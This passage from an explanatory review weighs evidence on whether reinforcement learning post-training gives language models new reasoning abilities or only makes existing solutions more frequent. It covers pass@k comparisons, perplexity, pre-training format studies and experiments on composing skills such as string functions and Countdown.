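| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Pass@256 fell more on the test problems. By step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer of them with 256 samples than the base model did.

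Part of this decline may come from training too long on too few problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. The last 300 steps added 16 points to pass@1 on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, a typical sign of overfitting. A larger and more varied training set might have reduced the decline.

### Which problems each model solved

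A trained model could gain some problems and lose others without this showing in the averages, so Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

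In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues said that the trained model solved very few problems that the base model never solved, and that it failed where the base model's accuracy was zero. Most of the gain came from problems that the base model already solved occasionally and the trained model solved more than 90% of the time. These results are more direct evidence for the elicitation view than a crossover is, because if training had built many new abilities, the trained models should have solved a fair number of problems that their base models never did.

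Yue and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample. AceReason-Nemotron's developers had reported that their model, which was trained by reinforcement learning, solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model failed to solve in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues write on their website that, with further sampling, the starting model solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. The starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so this result applies only to the reinforcement learning that came after distillation.

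A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, and researchers disagree about how much this distorts pass@k. The team therefore read the responses to problems that a model solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each had 25 such problems. At least one response reasoned correctly for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

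For AIME, they removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without writing out its reasoning, which left 18 of 30. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. They judged one case ambiguous and found correct reasoning for five of the other six. The trained model solved six problems that rarely, four of them with correct reasoning. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the base models' success.

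The standard for "correct" may have been lenient, though. The paper prints a base-model response to an AIME question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and labels it correct. The response uses a valid counting formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, giving the right answer, 73. The base model had found a way to solve the problem, but it got the right number partly by luck.

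### Could a better algorithm change the result?

To test whether GRPO was responsible for the losses, Yue and colleagues compared it with five other algorithms (DAPO, PPO, RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++). On the test problems, the trained models' pass@1 ranged from 23.8% for ReMax to 28.1% for RLOO. The base model solved 69.1% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, more than 40 points above every trained model's pass@1. The team calls this difference the sampling efficiency gap. If they are right that the base model sets the limit, training could still raise pass@1 a lot before reaching it.

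The same comparison is less favourable to the claim that training narrows what a model can solve. At k = 256, models trained with three of the six algorithms beat the base model on the test problems, by at most 0.6 points. On MATH500, all six trained models beat it, but the base model and the trained models all solved over 96% of the problems, which left little room for a difference. The GRPO model had trained for 150 steps. At that stage, the trained models had roughly the same coverage as the base model. Only GRPO was tracked through further training, and its clear losses came later.

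Other changes to the set-up didn't reverse the pattern either. Sampling 32 responses per question instead of 8 improved pass@128, but the base model still did better, although this run stopped at 220 steps for lack of computing power. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

Training usually makes responses more alike, so the team also tested whether this loss of variety explained the decline. They raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied, token by token, as the base model's. This improved its results slightly, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Lower token-level variety therefore explains only part of the decline.

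### Distillation as a comparison

Pass@k at large k does not always favour the model before training, so these results can be evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three models built on it, one trained by reinforcement learning, one instruction-tuned, and one distilled by fine-tuning on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well above the base model across the whole range of k. Post-training can therefore raise pass@k even at large k.

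The authors conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while reinforcement learning uses patterns the model already has. In distillation, a worked solution guides the student at every step, but in reinforcement learning the reward only scores responses the model has already written.

The formula at the start of this section doesn't capture this difference by itself. Li and Liu show that fine-tuning on examples can also be written as reweighting, as long as the starting model gives every example nonzero probability. Each response's multiplier is then its probability among the examples divided by its probability under the starting model, a ratio that can be enormous and can differ between correct solutions. With a right-or-wrong reward, all correct solutions to a question share the same multiplier, and training has to find them first. So "it is only reweighting"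 is a weak argument for the elicitation view unless it also accounts for how large the multipliers are and where the solutions came from.

The comparison covers only one distilled model and does not control for the amount of training. It also does not show whether the teacher's patterns came from its own reinforcement learning or from its base model.

### Does low perplexity show that a solution was within reach?

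Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim as well, that all the reasoning paths of the trained model already exist in the base model's distribution. Taken literally, this is a claim about strict support, which is true of any finite text. To give it more content, they measured perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as predictable as a coin toss.

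Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each problem from the base model and 16 from the trained model. They computed the perplexity of these responses under the base model. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own responses. They inferred that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses.

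Two problems are very few for a claim about all reasoning paths, but a larger sample would not fix the inference, because a response made of predictable tokens can still be too improbable to ever be sampled. For example, a 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of 1.2^−1000, or about 10^−79.

This doesn't show that the solution was out of reach either. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^−301, yet every 1,000 tosses produce one. A model can usually write the same solution in a vast number of ways, and its chance of solving the problem is the total probability of all the correct responses. If there were 10^76 correct responses, each with a probability of 10^−79, the model would solve the problem once in a thousand attempts. With only 10^69 such responses, the perplexity would be the same, but the model would solve the problem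 once in 10 billion attempts.

Averaging over tokens can also hide the most important step. Suppose a response has 999 routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and one decisive token with a probability of one in a million, perhaps the start of an unusual substitution. The response's perplexity is about 1.13, compared with 1.11 without the decisive token. That difference would be too small to notice given the normal variation between responses, even though the model takes the decisive step only once in a million attempts.

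The perplexity test shows that the trained model's style was not unusual for the base model. Very high perplexities under the base model would have counted against the elicitation view. But only sampling can show how often the base model reaches a solution, so the lists of solved problems are much better evidence than the perplexities.

### Models with known pre-training data

All these comparisons are limited because outsiders don't know what the base models were trained on. Qwen's pre-training data, for example, includes undisclosed synthetic mathematics and code. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on open datasets.

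Most of their models learned from general mathematical text and code, plus up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems solved with short programs. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million, also solved in code but in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solved in ordinary language. The team then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, mostly with PPO, and tracked which format the model used.

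A 150-million-parameter model already trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first pass over the training questions, and its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. So a good part of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from switching to the kind of solution the model was already best at.

This also suggests how training might make a model stop solving problems it could solve before, which ideal reweighting could not do. Suppose short programs solve most questions, but a few can be solved only by an explanation in words. A model that learns to write only programs will improve on average but stop solving those few. The experiment fits this account, since pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. When the team raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept producing some solutions in words and pass@64 held steady,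 with similar pass@1. The account may not hold for larger models, since Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced coverage.

Reinforcement learning usually favoured the format that was most accurate at the start, but not always. One model had seen OpenMathInstruct1 four times during pre-training and began by using its format in 62% of responses, against 28% for TinyGSM. Reinforcement learning shifted it to the TinyGSM format, which was more accurate. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but this time the model shifted to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and ended up less accurate. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of the training, but it shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a format even when the model already produces a more accurate one.

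The 1-billion-parameter model's results are harder to explain as pure amplification. After pre-training on the same three sets, it used ordinary language least often, and less accurately than the TinyGSM format. Reinforcement learning still moved it towards ordinary language, and it finished with higher accuracy than the small model. Reweighting alone would be unlikely to favour a format that began both rarer and less accurate, so the model probably got better at solving problems in words as it trained. Choosing among formats therefore can't fully explain the result, though it is still compatible with the elicitation view if repeated sampling could already have produced the better solutions.

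Training on GSM8K also helped with harder problems. For the 1-billion-parameter model with all three sets of worked problems, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. With TinyGSM as the only set, it rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. The models that gained the most points had already seen problems resembling MATH during pre-training, as the elicitation view predicts. But on recent AIME problems, pass@1 barely changed while pass@64 improved, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues usually found. This result suggests that training on easy questions can sometimes widen the range of harder ones a model solves.

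*Echo Chamber* offers unusually clean evidence that reinforcement learning selects among patterns from pre-training. Its evidence about reasoning ability is weaker, because a method of reasoning is harder to recognise than a format. The models were tiny by current standards, and the favoured format changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so extrapolating to models hundreds of times larger would be risky.

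### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero emphasized that the model began to check its work and try other approaches. If base models already do this, the behaviour can't be a product of reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues cite several earlier studies that traced this behaviour to base models, and they also found it in Qwen2.5-7B's long responses to hard AIME questions.

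The response about the 900 residents shows self-correction in a model that had no reinforcement learning and no examples of self-correction in its prompt. The model's first attempt gives a negative number of people. It then writes that "there is an error in our calculations" and starts again. The second attempt ends in an equation that can't be true, and the third gives 73.

The authors picked this response from 2,048 samples, so it shows that the base model can reflect but not how often it does. Training that made occasional self-correction routine would still be very valuable. We also can't tell from the response where the behaviour came from. Qwen's undisclosed synthetic data may have included solutions with self-checks, in which case the base model learned to reflect partly from another model's output.

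### How far the authors take the claim

To explain the limit they found, Yue and colleagues compare language models with Go programs. A program trained from scratch with reinforcement learning discovered new strategies in Go by playing against itself. A language model has far more possible action sequences to search, roughly 10^10,000 compared with 10^768 for Go, according to their talk. In a space that large, a model would almost never earn a reward without pre-training to guide it. Pre-training also keeps the model near familiar solutions, because most responses that stray far from them are nonsense and earn no reward.

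This makes finding something new hard, but not impossible. The paper suggests larger training runs, better exploration, rewards for intermediate steps, and interaction with tools as ways past the limit. Most of its experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tasks in which the model writes one response and receives one verdict, with no chance to run an experiment, look at the result and try again.

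They also ran a preliminary test on a stronger model, Magistral Medium, and found the same pattern. The French company Mistral released this model in June 2025 and trained it by reinforcement learning without distillation. It was close to the best reasoning models of its day, so the finding isn't limited to less capable models, but one preliminary test from 2025 is weak evidence for a claim about systems trained since.

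The paper and its website sometimes claim more than this evidence supports, as when they conclude that trained models remain bounded by their base models. But when asked whether they claim that reinforcement learning can't take reasoning beyond the base model, Yue and colleagues answered, "No, we're not making such a strong claim." They limit their conclusion to current methods and accept that larger models and more training data could change it. Their 450-step run used about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total. They said they were working on a comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model, which would test the claim on a far larger model and a much longer run.

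## The case that reinforcement learning builds new abilities from old ones

The reweighting formula describes one ideal round of training on one question. A real run has many rounds and many questions, and each round samples from the model that the previous round produced. Supporters of the creation view argue that a limit on one round therefore does not apply to the whole run, because practice on problems the model can sometimes solve may enable it to solve harder ones.

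### How small gains could add up

The argument can work for accessible support but not for strict support, which no number of updates can expand. Practice on other problems might raise a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in 1,000, and a later round of training could then make the solution common.

In an example with invented numbers, a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Developers train it on two-step tasks made of the same kinds of step.

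| Success per step | Success on a two-step task | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 35% |

At the start, the ten-step task is useless for training because the model would almost certainly never sample a success. But a group of 16 attempts at a two-step task has a 15% chance of containing one, so the model can learn from the short tasks right away. Once each step succeeds 70% of the time, a group of 16 attempts at the ten-step task has a 37% chance of containing a success, and the model can start learning from that task too.

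The illustration assumes that skill on short tasks carries over to long ones and that the model loses nothing important during training, but neither is guaranteed. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run also sampled from an updated model at every step, and its pass@256 fell. Repeated sampling and updating can take a model beyond its original abilities, but only experiments can show whether this happens.

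### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a task that pre-training was unlikely to have covered. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab". Another puts «» around every letter, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". The model has to predict the output of one function, or of several nested functions, without running any code.

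The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single functions. They showed it the definitions, had it write worked solutions and kept the correct ones. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, a method called rejection fine-tuning. After this, the model had to recall what a function did from its name.

In the second stage, the researchers hid the definitions and divided the functions into two sets. They trained the model on combinations of functions from one set, rewarding only correct final outputs, and tested it on combinations from the other.

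Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If the model could combine functions without further learning, it should then have solved about 81% of pairs. It solved fewer than 25%, and almost no problems with three or more functions. With reinforcement learning on pairs, the model solved 64% of pairs from the other set. Its accuracy also rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on those with four, although it had never practised more than two at once.

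The errors help explain this. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's responses to the three-function problems. Before training on pairs, the model mostly either ignored the nesting, for instance by working out only one function, or misread the order. After training, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common failure was a mistake within a single function. So training on pairs had taught it something about combining functions that training on single functions had not.

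On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model also grew with repeated sampling, from about 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024, the opposite of a crossover. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model often solved, the lead shrank as the number of samples grew. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new abilities because their benchmarks were full of problems the starting model could already solve. That fits Yue and colleagues' finding that their base model solved 69% of its test problems within 256 attempts, but it doesn't explain why the trained models fell behind on the rest.

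Reinforcement learning may have produced the string results by restoring a habit of handling nested functions that fine-tuning had suppressed. The original Llama model had surely read a lot of code with nested function calls. The first stage of training then used only single functions, so it may have taught the model to answer every problem as if it contained only one. One could check this by giving the original model the function definitions and asking it to solve combinations. If it did well, the trained model's understanding of nesting would have come from the original model, although its ability to solve these problems from the function names alone would still be new.

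### Supervised training and transfer

The researchers also trained a model on the pairs with repeated rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct solutions. It reached only 15% on pairs from the other set and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions. Both methods learn from the model's own attempts, but reinforcement learning also makes wrong attempts less likely. The result is little evidence of how fine-tuning on solutions from a better source would perform.

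Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the skill was specific to strings. They used Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks but used reinforcement learning only on strings. On Countdown puzzles with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after practice on single string functions and 35% after practice that included pairs. With four numbers, only the model that had practised pairs had any real success, at about 6%. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

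This is surprising if training only makes particular solutions more likely, because no solution to a string problem solves a Countdown puzzle. The model may have learned a general way of carrying one result into the next step. Or it may have learned only to keep working until it had used everything in the problem, a modest skill that would still transfer.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real problems rarely divide into such neat parts. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two existing problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. The researchers trained models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three problems. They trained the comparison models on the original, separate problems.

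| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on chains of three after training on separate problems | After training that included joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These large gains need not come from better combining. If the parts are independent, raising the smallest model's accuracy on each part from about 74% to 89% would be enough to raise its overall accuracy from 40% to 69%. *Composition-RL* itself offers another explanation, which is that the reward indirectly checks the model's work halfway through, because a correct final answer usually requires a correct intermediate answer. The experiment shows that training on pairs is useful, but not that it lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before, since the comparison models already solved at least 40% of the chains.

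### Longer puzzles and unseen patterns

A model can combine familiar steps in new ways by chaining more of them together or by arranging the same number differently. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) distinguish between the two in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*. They used Countdown because every solution has a definite structure. For example, 8 + 2 × 9 ÷ 3 follows the pattern A × B ÷ C + D, which forms a tree with an operation at every branching point.

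Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of five-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, up from 2%. On six-number puzzles, the share rose from 1% to 41%. The starting model was not much better than random guessing, though, so part of the gain probably came from learning to search systematically.

For the second kind of combination, the researchers removed the pattern A / B + C and 14 related four-number patterns from the training puzzles. They drew 1,024 responses to each test puzzle from the models before and after training. Each pattern had ten test puzzles, for a total of 10,240 attempts per pattern.

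| Pattern missing from training | Correct uses where the puzzle called for it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A / B + C | 127 (1.2%) | 5,631 (55%) |
| A / B + C / D | 24 (0.2%) | 7,159 (70%) |
| A / (B + C) + D | 0 | 619 (6%) |
| A / (B / C + D) | 0 | 438 (4%) |

The starting model could produce A / B + C and did so 1,335 times across the whole test, but mostly on puzzles where it didn't help. In the last two rows, it had no correct uses in 10,240 attempts, so its average success rate on those puzzles was probably below 1 in 3,400. After training, the rate was around 1 in 20. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, this is an expansion of accessible support.

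The evidence has a possible gap, because the reward accepts any correct expression and some Countdown puzzles have solutions in several patterns. The model may occasionally have earned a reward for using a missing pattern, unless the researchers also removed every training puzzle that such a pattern could solve.

Park and colleagues also found that some combinations are much harder to learn than others of the same length. In A / (B − C / D), the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the long expression after it. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an answer of this shape, with one number divided by an expression containing the other three, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for divisions with two numbers on each side. When the researchers had a model write each operation before both of its inputs, the gap between expressions with the long part on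 the right and those with it on the left mostly disappeared. Counting steps, as in the ten-step illustration, therefore leaves out part of what makes a problem hard.

Park and colleagues decline to say whether the training created new reasoning or brought back old reasoning. They consider their results compatible with both.

### When better steps are enough

If a model already knows how to put steps together, it might only need practice on single steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on four invented systems of algebra. In one system, each element is three letters, and the model combines two elements by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting from A = 0 and wrapping around after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B.

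Training used only single-operation problems, while the test problems needed two to five operations. A starting model had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the success rate was at least one in eight on 22.6% of those problems, and it averaged about 60% across that 22.6%.

They attribute this to what they call the multiplicative barrier, the same effect as in the ten-step illustration. In their example, raising the success rate of each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the success rate of the whole chain from 0.24% to about 17%. As evidence, they report correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between a model's success rate on whole problems and the product of its success rates on the steps. A high correlation shows that the two rise together, but not that they are equal, so the models may also have become better at combining steps.

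A bigger problem is that 128 samples are too few to show that a problem was out of reach. In Wang and colleagues' example, with a success rate of 0.24%, 128 attempts would all fail about 73% of the time, but 1,024 attempts would include a success about 92% of the time. Some of the 22.6% may have been problems of this kind, which more samples would have shown to be solvable from the start.

The study also found that Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly did not. Because training maximises the average reward, a large gain on common problems can outweigh the loss of a rarer skill.

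### Experiments in which combination failed

Other studies trained models on separate skills and got much weaker results. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on individual mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy on each, and then tested them on problems that required two of those skills together. Models that had learned both skills failed in almost all cases, and the exceptions involved closely related skills. On problems that called for a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

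*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on the combined tasks. It recommends that developers favour checkable multi-step problems over single-skill drills.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) challenge Yuan and colleagues most directly in *Select and Improve*. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10. The arithmetic wraps around after 10, and arbitrary symbols replace the numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the result instead and has to find the starting number.

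Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one or both of two strategies. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order. For an inversion problem, it carries an unknown x through them and solves for x at the end. Backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes the operations one at a time. Reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine operations instead of two to five.

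| Strategies in fine-tuning | Evaluation problems, before and after reinforcement learning | Inversion problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that started with both strategies learned to use each where it worked best. The models that started with only one became very good at the problems that suited it, but they made no progress on the others and did not develop the missing strategy.

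This may be partly because they had nothing to learn from. With 11 possible answers, guessing succeeds 9.1% of the time, so success rates of 11% and 12% suggest that most of the rewards went to lucky guesses. But the one-strategy models were right more than half the time on the shorter problems, even the unsuitable kind, and reinforcement learning on those problems didn't improve their results on the longer ones either.

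The researchers then linked several problems, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. When fine-tuning had included two-part examples, reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it did not improve accuracy, even though the model could solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens the ability to combine skills but does not create it, and they note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

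### Why the results conflict

The two studies began reinforcement learning with problems of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, the simplest combinations. Their starting model already solved 5% of problems with three functions, so it must sometimes have handled nesting correctly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts. If the model had almost no success on these at first, nearly every group of eight rollouts would have contained only failures, and training would have had nothing to reinforce. Two-part examples in fine-tuning would have solved that problem.

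*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with another string task. A model trained with reinforcement learning directly on chains of four functions stayed below 3% accuracy. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on composed solutions, it reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%. With an easier set of functions that never change a string's length, the figures were 48% and 61%. Most of the gain came from the supervised stage, so Yuan and colleagues' poor result with rejection fine-tuning doesn't hold for supervised training in general.

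| Study | Practice during reinforcement learning | Composed examples supplied beforehand | Result on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | None | Almost no gain beyond pairs |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs of functions | None | Large gains on three and four functions |
| Wang and colleagues | Single operations | None | Gains on two to five operations |
| *OMEGA* | Separate skills | None | Mostly failure |
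| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of three to five parts | None | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of three to five parts | Two-part chains | Large gain |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | Chains of four functions | None | Below 3% |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | Chains of four functions | Composed solutions | 50% to 61% |

*OMEGA* conflicts less with these results than it seems to. Yuan and colleagues also found that practicing skills separately fails to teach models to combine them, and they suggest that *OMEGA*'s training gave the models no incentive to do so. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded by training on single operations, probably because their models faced a different obstacle. An instruction-tuned model already knows how to work through a sum with several terms, so errors on individual operations were the main limit on performance. Yuan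 and colleagues' model was already accurate on single functions but ignored the nesting, and more practice on single functions could not fix that.

The tasks also differ in whether the model is told which skills to combine. A nested function call specifies which functions to apply and in which order. In an ordinary mathematics problem, the solver usually has to work out which skills to use. This could explain why *OMEGA*'s models failed even when they had both skills. Countdown requires such choices too, but a model can try many combinations and check each with simple arithmetic.

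Size and training method probably matter less. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model was about a fifth of the size of Yuan and colleagues', and they trained only a small set of added parameters. But Park and colleagues' model was equally small and still learned patterns missing from its training puzzles. The KL penalty is also an unlikely explanation. With Krishnamurthy and colleagues' coefficient of 0.05, the ideal formula multiplies the weight of a correct response by about 485 million, and doubling the coefficient made little difference to their main results.

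The choice of training problems can determine whether a small model learns. In Park and colleagues' study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed in all three runs that used only three-number puzzles. It also failed in all three runs that left out four-number patterns with a subtraction or division before a long final part. It succeeded in all three runs that used only four-number puzzles. Gradually increasing the difficulty therefore doesn't always help. The model needs problems that it can sometimes solve but that are too hard for simple strategies.

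### New ability or rearrangement?

One can accept all these results and still deny that the models gained new abilities. Before reinforcement learning, the models already knew every function in the string task and every operation in Countdown. The models that knew only one strategy never found the other, and *OMEGA*'s models almost never found a new kind of solution. On this account, reinforcement learning rearranges parts a model already has, and those parts limit what it can learn to do. Pre-training might even have supplied the skill of passing a result from one function to the next. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which builds on Yuan and colleagues' task, treats such routing as a basic module alongside the functions.

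The opposing view is that abilities are usually made of other abilities. Yuan and colleagues draw on the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people acquire new cognitive skills by combining old ones and then making the combination automatic. When someone who can add, subtract and multiply single digits learns long division, they can solve problems they could not solve before, and few people would call that a rearrangement of what they already knew. Wang and colleagues take a similar view of models, describing reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens single steps and thereby creates new abilities at the level of whole problems.

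The second answer better describes what a model can do in practice. The lead on five-function problems grows to 25 points, and the Countdown patterns went from no correct uses in 10,240 attempts to hundreds. It is hard to describe these results as making existing successes more frequent. But none of these experiments clearly shows that the model found a new method, so the first answer is better on that question.

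If the elicitation view counts any combination of known parts as a rearrangement, it no longer implies that sampling the starting model many times will reveal what a trained model can do. A starting model could have all the parts and still never combine them within any practical number of attempts. The parts would still limit what training could produce, but counting the problems that the starting model solves would not show where that limit is.

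## The case that the answer depends on the starting model

Several experiments on combining skills gave opposite results, apparently because the models had different abilities before reinforcement learning. Supporters of the conditional view generalise from these results and argue that whether reinforcement learning creates ability depends on the starting model.

Like the creation view, the conditional view holds that post-training sometimes gives a model new reasoning ability, and it adds a claim about when to expect this. The elicitation view is a claim about all post-training, so one clear exception would refute it. Elicitation may still describe most training in practice, if developers mostly use problems that their models already solve occasionally.

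### Measuring whole solutions and single skills

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements to take before post-training. Full-solution support is the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model performs each skill the solution needs when it does not have to decide which skill comes next. Suppose a problem asks for the price of a coat after a 15% discount and a delivery charge. To measure primitive coverage, one would give the model the original price and ask for 15% of it, then give it the discounted price and ask it to add the delivery charge.

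Together, the two measurements suggest what limits training on a task:

| Regime | Whole solutions | Single skills | Expected effect of reinforcement learning | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Large gains at pass@1, small ones at large k | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Limited composition | Very rare | Reliable | Gains at both small and large k if training samples some successes, otherwise none | Composed examples, easier problems, rewards for intermediate steps |
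| Limited acquisition | Very rare | Unreliable | Little or none | Mid-training, SFT or distillation first |

Li and Liu's four regimes also depend on how hard a behaviour is to sample, but Qu adds a separate test of the parts.

A model could also solve whole problems while failing tests of individual skills. Qu treats this as a warning about the measurement, because the tester may have chosen the wrong skills or written bad tests, or the model may have memorised the answers.

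To apply the framework, a tester takes verified solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, and splits them into steps. The tester then samples each problem many times and reads some of the correct responses to see how many rest on bad reasoning. The primitive coverage score is the success rate on the weakest skill, because one unreliable step can spoil a whole solution. A model that succeeds 99%, 98% and 40% of the time on three skills scores 40%. Before post-training starts, the tester has to set the thresholds that separate the regimes.

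Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If it finishes far more often with this help, it may have trouble putting the steps together. But part of the improvement will come from having fewer steps left. A model that gets each of five steps right half the time solves the whole problem 3% of the time, and 25% of the time if given the first three steps.

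### Three small models and two operations

To test the framework, Qu used Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a task with five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem needed two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. A program checked every intermediate string, so a correct final answer got no credit if an earlier step was wrong.

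Qu first gave each model different supervised training. Some versions learned only F, and others learned both operations. Some then received 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. Every version went through the same reinforcement learning, in three runs of 150 GRPO updates each. The table gives the single-attempt success rate on 150 held-out problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
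|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then did not help the two Qwen models. After training on 100 mixed examples, the same two models solved about 5% of problems with a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45% and 31%. Knowing each operation was therefore not enough for reinforcement learning to work when there were no complete solutions to reward.

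Gemma improved without any mixed examples. Qu later found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it could solve the same share of held-out problems, there would be about a 64% chance that a 150-problem test contained none it could solve, so the held-out test was too small to reliably detect such rare successes. This explanation would be stronger if the same count for the two Qwen models turned out to be at or near zero.

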